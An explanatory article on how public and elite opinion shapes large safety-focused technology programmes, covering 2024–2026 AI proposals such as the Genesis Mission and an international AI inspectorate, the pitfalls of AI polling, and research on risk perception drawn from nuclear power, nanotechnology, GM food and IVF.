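# Public opinion and elite attitudes towards large safety-focused technology programmes

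## What counts as a large safety-focused programme, and whose opinion matters

Governments occasionally set up a very large programme around a single technology, whether to build it before a rival does, to protect people from it, or to keep it under joint control. The United States used such programmes to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War and to put astronauts on the Moon in the 1960s. Since 2024, politicians, officials and researchers have proposed several for artificial intelligence (AI). Do the opinions of the public, or of the few people with direct influence over such decisions, affect whether a programme starts, gets funded, meets resistance or ends?

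Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, think the public's view matters a good deal. Their paper, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, argues that a body for overseeing AI may meet resistance if the public distrusts it, however well designed it is, and that officials have more room to act where people regard an institution as legitimate. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb, does not fit this view well. It cost about two billion dollars, and the public and most of Congress learned of it only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. But secrecy on that scale required a world war, and a peacetime programme normally has to publicly ask a legislature for money year after year.

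A *large programme* is a state or international effort with its own budget and organisation, costing billions, to build or control a technology. It is *safety-focused* if its stated main purpose is to prevent harm from a technology or to protect people from a danger. Safety must be the main purpose because almost any sponsor can claim that a programme will make people safer. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the lead of American AI laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A programme whose declared aim is to develop a technology first falls outside the definition, even if winning that race would protect people.

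### Three kinds of programme

In a *building programme*, the state pays for a powerful technology and directs the work, as the United States did with Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. In a *protective programme*, such as the Strategic Defense Initiative that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 to stop Soviet missiles in flight, the state tries to shield people from an existing danger. A *control programme* restricts a technology or puts it under an authority shared by several states, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

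Someone who supports one of these types of programme does not necessarily support the others. People may support a building programme simply because they want the product, or the jobs and prestige that come with it. To support a protective programme, they have to believe that the danger is real and that the protection would work. Control programmes are harder to accept because they mean accepting limits on one's own country and having some confidence that inspectors would catch another country cheating.

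Worry about AI can therefore push people in opposite directions. A voter who fears that a hostile state will get advanced AI first has a reason to support a crash programme at home and to oppose a treaty that she expects the other side to break. Her neighbour fears the machines themselves, whoever owns them, so he wants the treaty and dreads the crash programme. Both would tell a pollster that AI worries them. People also don't divide neatly into these two groups. Sargent and colleagues found that Americans placed a high value on US leadership in AI but, when they named an institution to run the most capable systems, tended to prefer shared ones.

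Attitudes depend on interests as well as beliefs. A company that would win contracts under a building programme might need a licence and have to admit inspectors under a control programme, so its executives can loudly support one kind of public involvement in AI and oppose the other in the same year.

Real programmes often fit more than one of these categories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, and it also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. A joint AI laboratory could likewise build powerful systems and restrict who may use them, and people might support it for either reason.

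### The AI proposals at the end of 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Congress would fund the programme, and the executive branch would receive authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the government's highest priority for filling orders.

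The commissioners did not set a budget or name an agency to run the work. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it would have to rely on contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. The stated goal is American leadership in AGI, and the recommendation does not mention safety. All twelve commissioners approved the report, but Congress is free to ignore its advice.

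A year later the White House made the same comparison, this time to promote faster science. On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission and is to combine federal supercomputers, datasets and AI models into one platform where researchers can train scientific models and automate experiments. The order's rules on cybersecurity and vetting users are there to protect the platform, not to protect the public from AI. One of the mission's projects, MeriTalk reported in *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, is to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components.

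The argument over Genesis is now about money, since the order made everything subject to congressional appropriations. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by late November 2026, more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. But both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. No final bill had passed, and the department was running on stopgap funding at the previous year's level, due to lapse on 11 December. Darío Gil, the official in charge, called Genesis a decade-long effort that cannot reach its intended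 scale unless Congress adopts it as its own project.

A third idea is a "CERN for AI", modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states finance together. In 2025, Sargent and other RAND researchers assessed it as one of several proposals for governing AI. They describe a laboratory that member states would fund jointly and that could provide services such as operating cutting-edge AI systems. The members would presumably also govern it, and the charter they wrote would determine whether safety was its main purpose. If the laboratory simply ran the best available systems for its members, it would be a jointly owned programme for building AI rather than a safety programme.

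An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would have safety as its main purpose from the start. Sargent and colleagues outline one version, an international body that would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the sites where companies train their models, and require real-time technical reports from systems in use. The IAEA depends on contributions from its member states, and an AI counterpart probably would too.

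The idea of an international body to oversee advanced AI gained supporters in the autumn of 2026, though they do not all want the same one. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed an international agency for the most advanced AI, with common safety protocols and mandatory risk assessments before release, according to *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece in the IPS Journal. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report.az, 2026) reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a narrower body, which would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents.

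Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to settle a safety "pact" at the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in November 2027. A Politico report, which enikos.gr summarised in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* in early December 2026, suggests that this is far off, because few people know what form the pact would take and both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to it. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Without the United States, an inspectorate would have no right to enter the most important laboratories, so the proposal has no powers for now, although it has many signatures.

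The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026, and the Chinese State Council confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but in most other writing superintelligence means a hypothetical system far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. A reader who confuses the two meanings will think the dialogue is more ambitious than it is.

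Bessent described the dialogue's aims before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The dialogue has safety aims, but it is not a large programme, because officials of the two governments conduct it and have announced no separate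 organisation or budget for it. A large programme could still grow from it.

Of these five efforts, only Genesis has commitments in the billions, and its purpose is faster science and American technological leadership. Safety is the main purpose of the inspectorate and the dialogue, but neither has comparable funding yet. None of the five is therefore a large safety-focused programme in operation. People who answer survey questions about such a programme for AI are judging something they have never seen, so "opinion" needs to be defined carefully.

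### Basic terms of opinion research

*Public opinion* is the spread of views across a whole population, which researchers estimate by questioning a sample. Sargent and colleagues, for instance, questioned 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 to estimate the views of all adults in the United States. They weighted the answers so that the sample matched the country in age, sex, race, education and income.

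*Elites* are people whose position gives them unusual influence over a decision: politicians, officials, military officers, leading scientists, company heads and editors. The word implies no praise. The few dozen legislators who write the spending bills for Genesis have more effect on its outcome than millions of voters who have never heard of it. Elites also act on what they think the public wants, which they can get wrong.

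*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. Nearly half of the RAND sample rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems ten out of ten, but respondents were not asked to weigh it against other issues. A person who gave it ten may still vote based on rents and hospital waiting times and never write to a representative about AI.

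When people broadly approve of something but care little about it, the result is often a *permissive consensus*, in which the public lets leaders act but does not demand that they do. For decades most western Europeans let their governments build the European Community on these terms. A programme's sponsors risk reading a favourable poll as demand when it shows only permission, and then finding that nobody outside the programme defends its budget.

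An *elite cue* is a signal from a trusted leader or party that people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. Few voters have thought about whether foreign inspectors should enter data centres. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Voters who trust him can adopt that position without studying the question, and those who distrust him can also use it to form a view, probably the opposite one.

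*Framing* means presenting a matter in a way that emphasises one aspect of it, such as danger, cost or rivalry. Gil has presented Genesis as a contest that the United States must not lose to China, as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He could just as truthfully have opened with another of its projects, which combines health and environmental data to look for the causes of chronic disease. People learn from a cue who supports a programme and from a frame what it is about, and an official's speech usually contains both.

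## What survey answers about such programmes measure

People asked about a programme they have never had reason to consider often work out an answer on the spot. They interpret the question, search their memory for anything relevant and choose from the answers on offer. Any of these steps can shift a result by ten or twenty percentage points, while the published margin of error is usually three or four.

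### How an answer arises

Survey answers can depend on how respondents interpret the question. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or harm, describing it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected more good. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose subjects include risks from AI, asked a similar question, and 48% expected more good. Its researchers suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made respondents think of hostile machines. They had also offered more answers between the extremes, and only 19% of their respondents expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. They could not tell what had caused the gap.

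People mean different things even by a plain phrase like "too fast". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brings up *The Terminator*. In voter research for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, people who had to choose whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more leaned towards economic disruption. So some people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast would prefer job protection to a safety inspectorate.

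A survey question can itself supply the reasons a respondent uses to answer it. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, by the survey firm Verasight, reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. The question began by telling them that "some experts" had proposed the pause, and it mentioned no experts who objected. The pause was favoured by 67% and opposed by 16%. For a respondent with no view of her own, those experts are an elite cue in favour of the pause.

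A *pseudo-opinion* is an answer that someone makes up on the spot to a question they had no view on. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. People have heard of AI, but an AI licensing authority is nearly as unfamiliar to them as Bishop's invented law. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how much they knew about AI, and 34% answered "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". These people's answers are still useful, because someone who knows little about AI may have firm views about unaccountable companies or meddling governments. But their answers about a licensing authority will mostly reflect those views, and could change once they learn what the authority would do.

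Finally, the respondent has to choose an answer. Some people will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable, particularly if they don't care much about the subject. Survey researchers call this *agreement bias*. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% agreed. It is hard to think of a reason to disagree, because the statement mentions no drawbacks and does not say what the switch would be. It could be a state licence for computer chips, a company's power to cut off its customers or a cable that somebody unplugs. The poll does not measure how many people would still agree if a government tried to build one of these.

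Results also depend on who answers. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, uses a probability panel, which invites randomly selected households to join. The AI Policy Institute bought its sample from web panels that anyone can join. It weighted the answers, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as volunteers' greater ease with technology.

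How pollsters recruit respondents may matter as much as how they word the question. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% said yes and 41% no. A few months later, Rethink Priorities put a very similar question to a paid online panel and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. There had been more news about AI in between, so the panel may not explain the whole difference. Among Rethink Priorities' respondents, people who seldom used the internet tended to be more worried about AI, so an online sample probably did not exaggerate the worry.

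### The pace of AI in four polls from September 2026

Four American polls asked about the pace of AI in September 2026, when heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States.

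In a national poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked adults what AI companies in the United States should do. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes four possible answers. The strictest, chosen by 30%, was to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. In *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Egyptian news site El Balad reports that 14% chose the present pace and 5% a faster one.

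Reuters/Ipsos asked that month whether a slowdown would be good or bad. CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely and that the common wish was to slow it down.

The table compares the first three with an earlier poll from the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which let people answer that they were not sure.

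| Poll | Answers | Share choosing each |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Too quickly; about right; too slowly | 64%; 27%; 8% |
| Pew, February | Too quickly; about right; too slowly; not sure | 63%; 19%; 2%; 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down; present pace; faster | 30%; 47%; 14%; 5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | A slowdown would be good; bad | 55%; 13% |

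Based on headlines alone, the share of Americans who want to restrain AI could be 30%, 55%, 64% or 77%. The last figure is the sum of Quinnipiac's 30% and 47%. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions, because the September polls took place within weeks of each other.

AP-NORC asked people to judge the present pace of AI and did not mention any remedy. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still believe that the government would make matters worse. Quinnipiac asked what should be done, and the share favouring restraint was 13 points higher. One likely reason is that its answers gave a purpose for stopping or slowing down, which was to allow time to evaluate safety. That appeals even to some people who have no complaint about the current speed. The mix of answers may also have helped, since two of the four were forms of restraint and "slow down" looked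 like the moderate one.

Reuters/Ipsos found a much smaller majority for a slowdown than Quinnipiac did, but 32% of its respondents called it neither good nor bad. Among those who took a side, 81% favoured a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of those who chose an answer wanted companies to stop or slow down. The two polls therefore agree closely on the balance between supporters and opponents, and differ mainly in how many people their questions pushed to take a side.

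The Pew result suggests something similar. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. The share saying "too quickly" was almost identical in the two polls, but the other two answers together drew 21% in Pew's poll and 35% in AP-NORC's. The polls were seven months apart, so this is not a controlled test, but it would make sense for people without a view to choose "about right" when they have to answer.

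CBS and Quinnipiac asked about different kinds of stop. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI altogether, while 30% in the Quinnipiac poll supported stopping powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A campaigner for a permanent halt can't cite the 30% as support, because many of them may only want a test before release. Just Capital, an organisation that rates large American companies, combined two answers in 2026 by offering "pausing or slowing" as a single option. Among people who use AI daily, 78% supported it, but that figure doesn't show how many of them wanted a pause.

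The simplest finding, that most respondents think AI is moving too fast, holds up best. In a January 2026 poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about 60% of registered voters said that the *use* of AI, as distinct from its development, was moving too quickly. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. Both polls found a clear majority despite using different samples and question wording. These answers don't measure what respondents would accept in order to slow AI down.

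### Putting safety first while keeping up with China

The September polls also found support for an AI race with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, according to El Balad. CBS News found that most people thought the country must develop AI faster than China. AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be for the government. About 80% rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, the Los Angeles Times reports, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

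The gap between Quinnipiac's 69% and AP-NORC's figure may come from how the two polls group answers. When Quinnipiac asked about guardrails for AI, it combined "very important" with "somewhat important" to reach 91%, and it probably did the same for China. AP-NORC reports only the top two answers on its scale, which leaves out lukewarm supporters. In a summer survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), which also counted only the top two answers as support, 43% called American leadership in AI "extremely" or "very" important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all.

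Rating questions let respondents approve of both slowing AI development at home and staying faster than China, because a high rating for one doesn't lower the rating for the other. Many people evidently do want both. But both are possible only if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and still stay faster, or if China slows down too. Pew found that Americans who had a view were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was. If China is ahead, as they believe, only an agreement with China could achieve both goals. This is an argument for a control programme, but probably few of these respondents have thought it through.

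A forced choice makes people rank the goals. In Quinnipiac's poll, according to El Balad, 81% said that safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar question put to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. About 80% preferred a careful approach that would manage risks to the United States, and about 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. These results are good evidence that most Americans put safety first when they have to choose, so a sponsor would be wrong to read the 69% as a mandate to race.

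These survey answers are weaker evidence about what people would give up. Fox's respondents could assume that a careful America would still win the AI race. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in one question, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Yet 77% of the same sample had said that AI companies should stop or slow down. Those people would see a delay as a benefit, so the question hardly tested what they would give up. A tougher question would ask whether people would support the standards if they might let a Chinese company win the race, or would raise the respondent's taxes by a stated amount.

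Agreement between the parties also depends on the goal. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, but Republicans were more likely to call competition with other countries highly important. Officials therefore have a reason to talk about control when they want support from both parties, though they can talk about competition with China if they need only Republicans.

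### What survives rewording

Wording tests show which survey results are reliable enough to use. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is a good recent example because much of it used forced choices with varied alternatives. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. However, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

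Support for a temporary ban, lasting until research had proved the stronger systems safe, was 63% or 21%, depending on which other options respondents were offered. When the institute offered no alternative, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. That statement is slightly narrower than the ban, and agreement bias will have raised the figure somewhat, but a campaign could easily present the 82% as support for a moratorium.

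The institute ran a similar test on data centres, this time wording the ban identically in both versions. Given a choice between a local ban and data centres without any AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38%, below support for the alternative, when the alternative included safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and help for workers.

Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about federal oversight of advanced AI, and was lowest for government testing on national security grounds. Coordinating standards with allied countries, the proposal closest to international control, had less support than any of the eight, with 55% in favour and 26% against. Voters in this survey clearly prefer required safeguards to none, and the preference does not depend on a single phrase. The figures are much weaker evidence of what voters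 think about any particular institution.

The institute has an interest in these results. It describes its research as independent, but its report, titled *The AI Safety Majority*, is plainly making a case. The survey questions mentioned dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and drawbacks of regulation including slower innovation. The option without regulation left users with all responsibility for illegal activity, a position few defenders of the industry would choose as their best argument. According to one heading in the report, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the report's own figures show 61% of them choosing government-led standards over company-led ones. The institute did publish the full wording and results, which is more than many sponsors do.

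It also checked its panel in 2023 by having YouGov ask some of the same questions, and the results were close. But YouGov relies on online volunteers too, so both samples could be wrong in the same direction if volunteers differ from other people in their attitudes to AI.

Rethink Priorities ran its test in April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov had asked about the pause in three ways and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities suspected that some people were giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted. One version of YouGov's question said that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities changed this to "some" technology leaders and added the opposing view of others. In results from 2,444 adults, weighted to match the population, support fell to 51%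 and opposition rose to 25%, while 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

The researchers thought their more neutral wording might explain the drop. YouGov's results cast some doubt on this, since one of its three versions also included a short opposing statement and still found 60% in support and 21% opposed. Differences between the panels may explain part of the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one even in the least favourable version, but a pause with 51% support is in a much weaker political position than one with 61%.

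Rethink Priorities wrote that its findings could inform "advocacy efforts regarding AI risk mitigation", so it had an interest in finding high support. It still reworded the question in a way likely to reduce support, reported the lower result and warned that some answers might be pseudo-opinions. The majority it found is therefore more believable than one from a sponsor that asked only once, using the wording most likely to win support.

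### Approval without urgency

When the same survey asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. Yet in the YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities was replicating, 46% had said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People can truthfully report concern about human extinction when asked, even if they rarely think about it otherwise.

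In the December 2025 Fox poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. But asking people how worried they are about AI can't show whether they would think about it when voting.

WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to back a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI. This is a real preference, but the same voters might say as much about a candidate who promised cheaper medicines or better roads. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask voters to weigh AI against those issues. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't measure salience either, because voters are predicting other people's views as much as stating their own.

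Journalists and campaigners often overlook this distinction. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute's first poll found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* presented this as a clear message to policymakers. A politician who had also seen the figures on daily worry could reasonably have read the result as a permissive consensus.

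### A checklist for polls on a large programme

Suppose a newspaper reports that three-quarters of the public support an international AI inspectorate. Four questions help readers decide how far to rely on that figure.

1. Did the question give a price? Pollsters in the 1960s asked about Apollo's cost, but most questions about AI mention only delay. An inspectorate would need a budget and might raise the price of services that people use every day.
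2. Did it say who would run the programme? In the December 2025 Fox poll about 80% of voters wanted careful development, but they split over who should oversee it: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.
3. Did it offer a serious alternative? For an inspectorate, that could be national regulation or voluntary testing by companies, each with the best argument its supporters would make.
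4. Did it measure importance, by making people rank the programme against other things they want from the government?

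## How attitudes to a new technology form and change

A poll records opinion at the time it is taken, but a large programme can take ten years, so its sponsors also need to know what could change people's minds. Researchers have concentrated on five influences: dread of the danger, trust in the people in charge, cultural values, personal benefit, and shocks such as accidents and scandals. Most of this research examined attitudes to a technology rather than to a government programme, and attitudes to the two can move in opposite directions.

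### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several small groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. These experts ranked X-rays 7th, while the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The League members and students ranked nuclear power first even though they thought it killed very few people in an average year.

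To explain this, the researchers used ratings of each hazard's qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Average ratings for dread and for how likely an accident was to be fatal predicted the lay rankings of the 30 hazards almost perfectly. In later work, Slovic grouped most of these qualities into two. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and *unknown risk* is high for those that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

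Advanced AI would probably score high on both, which may be one reason most people support oversight of a technology they know little about. But Slovic's near-perfect predictions were for group averages. When the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg looked at individuals, ratings of this kind explained only about a fifth of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was. Dread helps explain why the public fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but it is much less useful for explaining why one person opposes a power station and her neighbour doesn't.

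### Trust in the people in charge

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a modified crop or an AI system is safe, so they have to decide whether to believe someone who says it is. Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist, proposed that people who trust the companies and scientists using gene technology see larger benefits and smaller risks in it, and then accept or reject it based on those two judgements. He tested this explanation in a survey of 1,001 people in Switzerland, published in 2000, and the answers fitted it well.

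In another study from the same year, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked American students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk for hazards the students knew little about, but not for familiar ones. If this holds more widely, trust should matter most at the start of a programme, when hardly anyone understands the technology.

Neither survey could show that trust came first. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) examined British attitudes to genetically modified food and found that their data better fitted the reverse order, in which people trusted regulators more if they already liked the technology. If trust comes first, a government can win support for a technology by making its regulator more credible, but if trust mostly follows from attitudes, appointing a new regulator will change few minds.

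For AI, the link between trust and public attitudes depends on whom people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Raising trust in the companies might therefore help a building programme and weaken support for a control programme. These are again correlations from a single survey, so it is unclear whether the trust or the policy views came first.

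### Cultural values and the nanotechnology experiments

Two people can read the same balanced account of a technology and then disagree more about it than they did before. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls the tendency behind this *cultural cognition*. People more readily believe that an activity is safe if they admire it, and that it is dangerous if they disapprove of it. Someone who admires private enterprise, for example, has a reason to doubt warnings about industrial pollution, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business.

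The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* describes an experiment by Kahan and his colleagues with 1,850 Americans. The researchers chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of billionths of a metre, because hardly anyone could have taken an opinion on it from a politician. Some participants received no information, and others read a balanced account of the risks and benefits.

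*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that about 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% were willing to say whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Many of these answers were presumably pseudo-opinions. Reading an account of nanotechnology divided people according to their values. Compared with those who had read nothing, readers with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely to see mainly benefits, and readers with egalitarian and communitarian values were more likely to see mainly risks.

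In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the arguments to fictional experts. Participants tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When they saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate, their views converged. This suggests that a sponsor should look for supporters with different politics before a programme becomes known as one party's project.

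In the third experiment, some participants read that nanotechnology could protect people from frightening dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, and came to see nanotechnology itself as riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that the anxiety spread from the danger to the technology meant to reduce it. A government that promotes an AI programme as protection against AI-designed pathogens could similarly make people more afraid of AI, though that fear might help the programme if its purpose were to restrict AI.

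Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was poised to cause political conflict, as nuclear power and genetically modified crops had. It did not, and no mass movement formed against nanoparticles after manufacturers put them into sunscreens and clothing. The experiments show that people can easily split along the lines of their values, but in ordinary life politicians or campaigners probably have to take opposing sides first.

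### Visible benefit and sudden shocks

People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, even though many technologies are high in both. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested whether changing one judgement changes the other by giving participants information about only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Participants who learned that the benefits were large often lowered their estimate of the risk, though they had been told nothing about it. The researchers concluded that people partly consult a general feeling about the technology, which good or bad news can shift.

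A visible benefit may also change what people do. John Knight and colleagues (2007) ran fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries, where they sold ordinary fruit labelled as organic, conventional or "spray-free" genetically modified. In several countries, a substantial share of customers chose the fruit labelled as modified when it was the cheapest. Customers who would have opposed the technology in a survey may have bought the fruit for its lower price and fewer pesticides.

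Shocks change attitudes faster than prices do. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They argued that most people hear about an accident or a warning from journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, any of whom can make it seem more or less serious. The reaction can then cause further damage, such as lost sales or new laws, far beyond the original harm. Nuclear accidents are the best-known cases.

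The effect of a shock on public attitudes is hard to measure because researchers rarely have survey data from before it. Lynn Frewer, Susan Miles and Roy Marsh (2002) had data on British attitudes to genetically modified food from before, during and after a burst of alarming news coverage in spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell when it died down, but perceived benefits stayed lower. Trust in the regulators did not change. A sponsor who waits for the fear to pass may therefore find that people worry less about the technology but still see less benefit in it than they did before the scare.

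### Genetically modified food and in vitro fertilisation

Several of these influences combined to shape European attitudes to genetically modified food. In February 1996 British supermarkets began to sell purée made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. In March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to humans. That autumn, modified soya beans arrived from the United States mixed with ordinary ones, and food companies used them in many products, at first mostly without labels.

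Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, asked about genetically modified food in 1996 and 1999. Among people with a definite view, support fell in most member states, including Britain, where it dropped from about two-thirds to under half. Several governments announced in 1999 that they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new modified crops until 2004.

The same surveys found much more support for genetic tests and for medicines made with modified organisms, so fear of genetic engineering alone does not explain why some Europeans rejected the food. George Gaskell and colleagues concluded from the 1996 data that people would tolerate some risk in an application they considered useful and morally acceptable, but that moral doubts acted as a veto. Modified soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit to justify any risk.

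In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, met strong moral objections at first. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans considered it "against God's will". The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. In 2024, 70% told the Pew Research Center that access to IVF was a good thing and 8% that it was a bad thing.

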